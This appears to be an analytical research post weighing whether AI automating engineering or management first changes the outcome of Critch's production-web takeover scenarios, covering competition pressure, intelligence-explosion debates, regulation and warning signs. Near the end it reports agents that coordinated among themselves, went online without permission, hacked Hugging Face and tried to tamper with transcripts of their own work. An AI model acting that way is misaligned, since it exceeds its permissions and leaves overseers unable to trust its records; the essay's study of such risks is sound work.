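| A manager-assistant decides what to build and instructs coding assistants | Engineering first | Begun | Agents direct other agents on set projects, while people make most planning decisions |
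| Companies sell a management assistant that recommends business decisions | Management first | Begun | General office agents do parts of this |
| Managers let software direct their staff | Management first | Begun | Scheduling and rating tools, and a few AI-run shops |
| Software replaces managers in nearly every industry, sometimes chief executives | Management first | Not seen | Companies are cutting managers, but software has rarely taken over the whole job |
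| An engineer-assistant appears after the web has formed | Management first | Happened, but early | Coding agents came before any web |
| Mostly automated companies trade in materials, property, construction and utilities | Both | Not seen | People run these companies and sign their contracts |
| Robots can build almost anything from materials, a site and electricity | Both | Not seen | Automated factories make a limited range of products |
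| The companies can run with no outside input | Both | Not seen | Every large company depends on suppliers with human staff |
| Software and robots replace nearly all workers at these companies | Both | Not seen | Less hiring, few layoffs |
| The companies abandon human banks and leave no paper trail | Both | Not seen | Companies still pay through banks and keep accounts |
| People cannot stop the companies, and vital resources run out | Both | Not seen | Governments can still close a company |

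The entry on jobs is based partly on Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. An AI company's customers are likely to be keener on AI than other firms, so if mass replacement were common, it should have appeared there first.

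Nothing in the table comes close to a closed loop of physical supply. AI agents run on chips and electricity from companies that employ many people, and those companies buy parts and repairs from thousands of others. A single missing part can break the loop. Suppose a factory needs 200 kinds of part, and each kind independently has a 99 per cent chance of being available from an automated company. The chance that automated companies can supply all 200 is only about 13 per cent. Factories can sometimes redesign a product to avoid a missing part, but a person or software has to do the redesign.

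Nearly all the steps that have happened or begun involve office work, where companies can adopt AI through a software subscription. The physical steps need machines, land and permits, so progress in coding is weak evidence of when they might follow.

### Engineering first, or both at once?

Older workplace software supports a case for management first. Programs were scheduling shifts and timing warehouse workers before language models could write useful code, and the OECD found such tools common, especially in the United States. If the routes differ only in which job software entered first, adoption has followed the management-first route, at least at the bottom of the hierarchy.

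In Critch's story, though, the management assistant takes over whole jobs and moves up to more senior ones. Scheduling programs automated only part of a supervisor's job, often by fixed rules, and left decisions about products, prices and investments to people. They could still make a later takeover quicker, because a firm that already sends its staff instructions through an app can connect a more capable management system to it without changing much on the shop floor.

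The order also varies by industry. A software company may hand its coding to AI while its managers work as before, and a delivery company with no programmers may have software assign every driver's route. Many ordinary firms seem to follow neither of Critch's two routes. AI seems to be arriving in them one department at a time, as Grey and Segerie describe, with sales and marketing usually among the first.

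The industries are linked, however, because a delivery company buys its AI from a developer, and the developers automated engineering first. The order in which developers automate their own work affects which tools everyone else can buy. Office agents such as Cowork, for example, grew out of coding agents. Engineering-first is therefore the best single description of current adoption. It fits AI companies well but fits the average firm poorly, because the average firm still does most of its work without AI.

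Present adoption differs from Critch's engineering-first version in when the manager-assistant appears. In his version it appears only after the production web has formed. In 2026, companies are already building parts of a manager-assistant, although no production web exists and engineers still review much of the code. Critch and Russell's later retelling also brought the second assistant forward, but in that version the second assistant was the engineer-assistant. Claude already makes about 30 per cent of the planning decisions in coding sessions, so the period in which software does the building and people alone decide what to build may be short.

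## Whether the order changes the outcome

AI companies automated engineering first, and management is following sooner than it does in Critch's engineering-first story. If Critch is right, neither the order nor the timing affects the outcome. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he treats competition as a control loop that rewards faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including people. The loop works the same way whichever function companies automate first, "as long as they both eventually get automated". Similarly, he argues that it doesn't matter whether banks automate themselves or lose their business to automated rivals, provided that machines end up handling the money.

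The argument needs three premises:

- Competition is strong enough to remove companies that keep slow human steps.
- Software can take over both management and engineering, and eventually does.
- Nothing that people learn or do after the first takeover prevents the second.

Critch states the first premise, makes the second a condition, and doesn't state the third. Calling the process agent-agnostic doesn't establish the third, because the term concerns who carries out each step, not when. It may not matter who leads the group to the restaurant, but it could matter whether someone reads the reviews before they set off or after they order.

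Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, seems to allow that the order could matter. Writing as tkgilbert, he applied the concept to "path-dependent behaviors", which depend on what happened earlier. He would explain them by the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or effective regulation, rather than by what particular firms do. The order of automation could then affect the outcome if it changed that structure.

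### How strong the pressure is

One reader complained that the companies in nearly all of Critch's scenarios always make the most efficient change. Software replaces workers as soon as it can do their jobs, and automated systems displace banks as soon as the banks are too slow. Companies in real markets have much more room to be inefficient. Only 18 per cent of American firms used AI in any function last winter, and most of the firms that didn't are still in business. Critch cites research showing that companies sometimes race to the top or the middle on safety, and that competition probably works differently in different industries.

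He could still be right despite this slack, because a production web needs only enough automated companies to supply one another and could form while most firms remained inefficient. Slack does, however, leave time between the first takeover and the second.

Christiano thought the pressure was weak even without slack, and his estimate for someone who saves 95 per cent of their income when the average is 99 per cent can be checked. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share of the world that this person keeps, relative to their original share, is

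*G*^(*s*/*a* − 1)

where *G* is the growth of the economy, *s* is the person's saving rate and *a* is the average rate. For the 10,000-fold growth in his example, this gives 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 per cent. Christiano said about half. His figure fits better if people spend a part of their whole wealth each time the economy doubles, which leaves 58 per cent. Either way the loss is slow. Growth of 10,000-fold takes about 310 years at 3 per cent a year, and 35 years at 30 per cent.

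The result depends heavily on how much of their income people need to spend:

| Saving rate, when the average is 99% | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano also thought the order unimportant, but for nearly the opposite reason. He expected people's safety and present living standards to cost very little in such a rich economy, so the top row is the relevant one. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers. He thought that if competition did serious harm, it would be through war or a scramble for resources in space, and he doubted that the differences between Critch's stories would much affect either.

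Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he was worried about the early years. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values, but a business culture focused only on efficiency develops in one of them, too gradually for the two governments to notice and negotiate. That country becomes more productive and starts to threaten its rival, which then tolerates the same culture at home.

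Christiano asked why the efficient culture would pull ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. Critch answered that anyone who wants more influence will often find it easiest to copy the efficient companies or invest in them. This explains how the efficient culture would spread once it was ahead, but not why it would get ahead.

One possible source of the pressure is the time that check-ins take. If check-ins made a company grow a tenth more slowly than its rivals, it would still have 40 per cent of its original share after the rivals had grown 10,000-fold. The pressure is much stronger where the company that replies fastest wins the whole order, as in Grey and Segerie's steel market.

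### Whether both takeovers happen

Some jobs may resist automation for a long time. The economists Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of growth to past automation and found that automation speeds growth up, but very slowly. In their model, output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. They attribute this to "weak links", the slow tasks that people still do, which hold back everything else when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

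If management is a weak link, people at a company on the engineering-first route could spend decades still deciding what its software builds. But a weak link is also the most profitable part of a company to automate, as the managers' decisions were at the cement company. Critch's "eventually" is therefore plausible, but it could mean next year or the second half of the century.

### What people could do between the takeovers

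The length of that gap matters if people can use it to prevent the second takeover. Suppose that, in each year after the first takeover, there is some chance that governments or companies agree on a lasting limit that does this. The table shows how likely the second takeover is to happen anyway.

| Years between the takeovers | If the yearly chance of a lasting limit is 10% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
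| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% |

The percentages are invented, but they show that Critch's conclusion holds only if the yearly chance of a lasting limit is close to zero. He supports this assumption in v.1c, where countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind, so no limit lasts. If some limits do last, the order can change the outcome by changing either the length of the gap or the chance of a limit.

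### AI research first, or the whole economy?

Researchers disagree about how much warning society will get, partly because they disagree about where AI will have its main effect. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that the main effect will be in ordinary work. They estimate that R&D produced about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, or 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points a year. About half came from capital, such as more and better equipment. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour, so developers can earn far more by automating ordinary jobs.

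They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. AI that could do the rest, such as preparing tissue samples, could probably already do most other jobs. They therefore expect the change to be "diffuse and salient". Everyone would notice waves of job losses, spread over years or decades, before AI transformed science or made growth explosive.

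On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* objected that past figures reflect the limits of human researchers, who take 28 years to raise and train and can think hard for only a few hours a day. He also expected companies to automate research early because it is so valuable, arguing that money spent on automating one narrow task could instead go towards artificial researchers able to automate 100,000. One of the article's two writers told another critic that their claim was about output. The writer said that automating R&D alone would raise output much less than automating other labour, since inventions also need infrastructure, tools and people to put them to use.

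This may well be right about value, but the most valuable use of AI need not come first. The example of medical scientists also applies poorly to AI research, which involves no tissue samples. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unrivalled data on how they do it. Events so far support them. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while most firms elsewhere used no AI.

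Whether this leads to an explosion depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill measure this with a number *r*, where doubling research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^*r*. If AI does all the research, each improvement brings the next one sooner when *r* is above 1, and the acceleration fades when *r* is below 1.

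Chan, Winter and colleagues give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. They calculate that, at those values and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation.

But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that it accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. If computing power stopped growing, the effective value of *r* would fall by two-thirds under a standard production formula, to between 0.4 and 0.6. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They got opposite answers depending on whether they allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*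 adds another limit, since two teams producing the same result are worth no more than one. The question remains open, and much of the data that could settle it is inside AI companies.

The two views imply that institutions will have very different amounts of time to respond. If Erdil and Barnett are right, voters and governments will have lived through years of disruption before the most powerful systems arrive, and will probably want to act. If there is an explosion, Ho and Whitfill warn that progress could accelerate before most of the world knows about it. The European Union's rules on AI in employment may take more than three years from the law's passage to take effect. At ten times today's pace, that delay would span more than 30 years' worth of progress at the current rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare responses in advance and activate them when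 the evidence appears.

However, broad automation isn't clearly safer. It could let software take over engineering and management at about the same time. It would also reach the construction firms and utilities that a production web needs, whereas an explosion confined to AI companies would produce better software but not physical materials such as cement.

### Warnings and the people who can act on them

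The order also affects what people see during the gap. On the management-first route, employees suffer first, and they notice when software dismisses them and can complain to a union or a newspaper. On the engineering-first route, the first failures look like ordinary software faults, which a company can often fix without telling anyone. Management-first automation should therefore provoke more public resistance, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table.

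A sceptic could reply that people tend to fix whatever has just failed. An unfair dismissal might lead to a law about dismissals, and a software failure to better tests, but the law would not keep people in charge of engineering, nor would the tests keep them in charge of management. Public warnings help only if people see that the problem extends beyond one department.

To act, people need both time and an understanding of what is going wrong. A long gap between the two takeovers gives them more time, but on the engineering-first route it also gives engineers more time to lose their skills. The management-first route avoids this problem because engineers keep practising until the second takeover. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues also warn that if AI companies need far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people whom hardly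 anyone can check.

But an engineer who sees the danger may achieve little without the authority to act. On the management-first route, the engineer still has to persuade a board that may already be ignoring its own chief executive's warnings. A manager on the engineering-first route can stop a project immediately and hire an outside expert to examine it. This is an advantage only if the manager suspects that something is wrong and there are still experts to hire.

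### Which laws apply first

A company that automates management first faces existing law almost immediately. Directors must be human in much of the United States, and the EU treats software that hires or dismisses people as high-risk. A company that starts with engineering faces far fewer rules. California, New York and the EU have introduced reporting requirements or codes for advanced AI, but Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which measurements to report. Companies that take the engineering-first route can therefore automate much of their work before a regulator has a reason to examine it.

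The laws on management apply to the second takeover just as they would have applied to the first, but a regulator may find them harder to enforce later. By then the company may be richer, its customers may depend on it, and other countries may be offering looser rules, as in v.1c. The order matters here only if governments would have enforced the law early on, and the proposed delay to the EU's employment rules is a reason to doubt that they would have.

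### How capable the management software is

On the management-first route, companies hand management to relatively weak software, which makes mistakes that people can recognise. If AI companies automate their research first, the manager-assistant that other companies eventually buy could be much more capable. It would probably make fewer ordinary mistakes, but people would find it harder to notice if it worked against them.

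According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests in 2026, each meant to work alone. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. A company board that supervises an automated chief executive through its records would have little protection against such tampering.

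There are two good reasons to doubt that the order affects capability much. First, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating R&D is not enough to produce superintelligence. If so, software that is excellent at AI research might still be a mediocre manager. Second, developers sell much the same general models for coding and office work, so a company that automates its management in 2030 will use the models available in 2030, whether or not it automated its engineering first.

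That second reason applies to the cement company but not to the companies that build the models. If they let AI take over their research several years earlier, the models on sale in 2030 could be far more capable, and every other company's board would be choosing among them.
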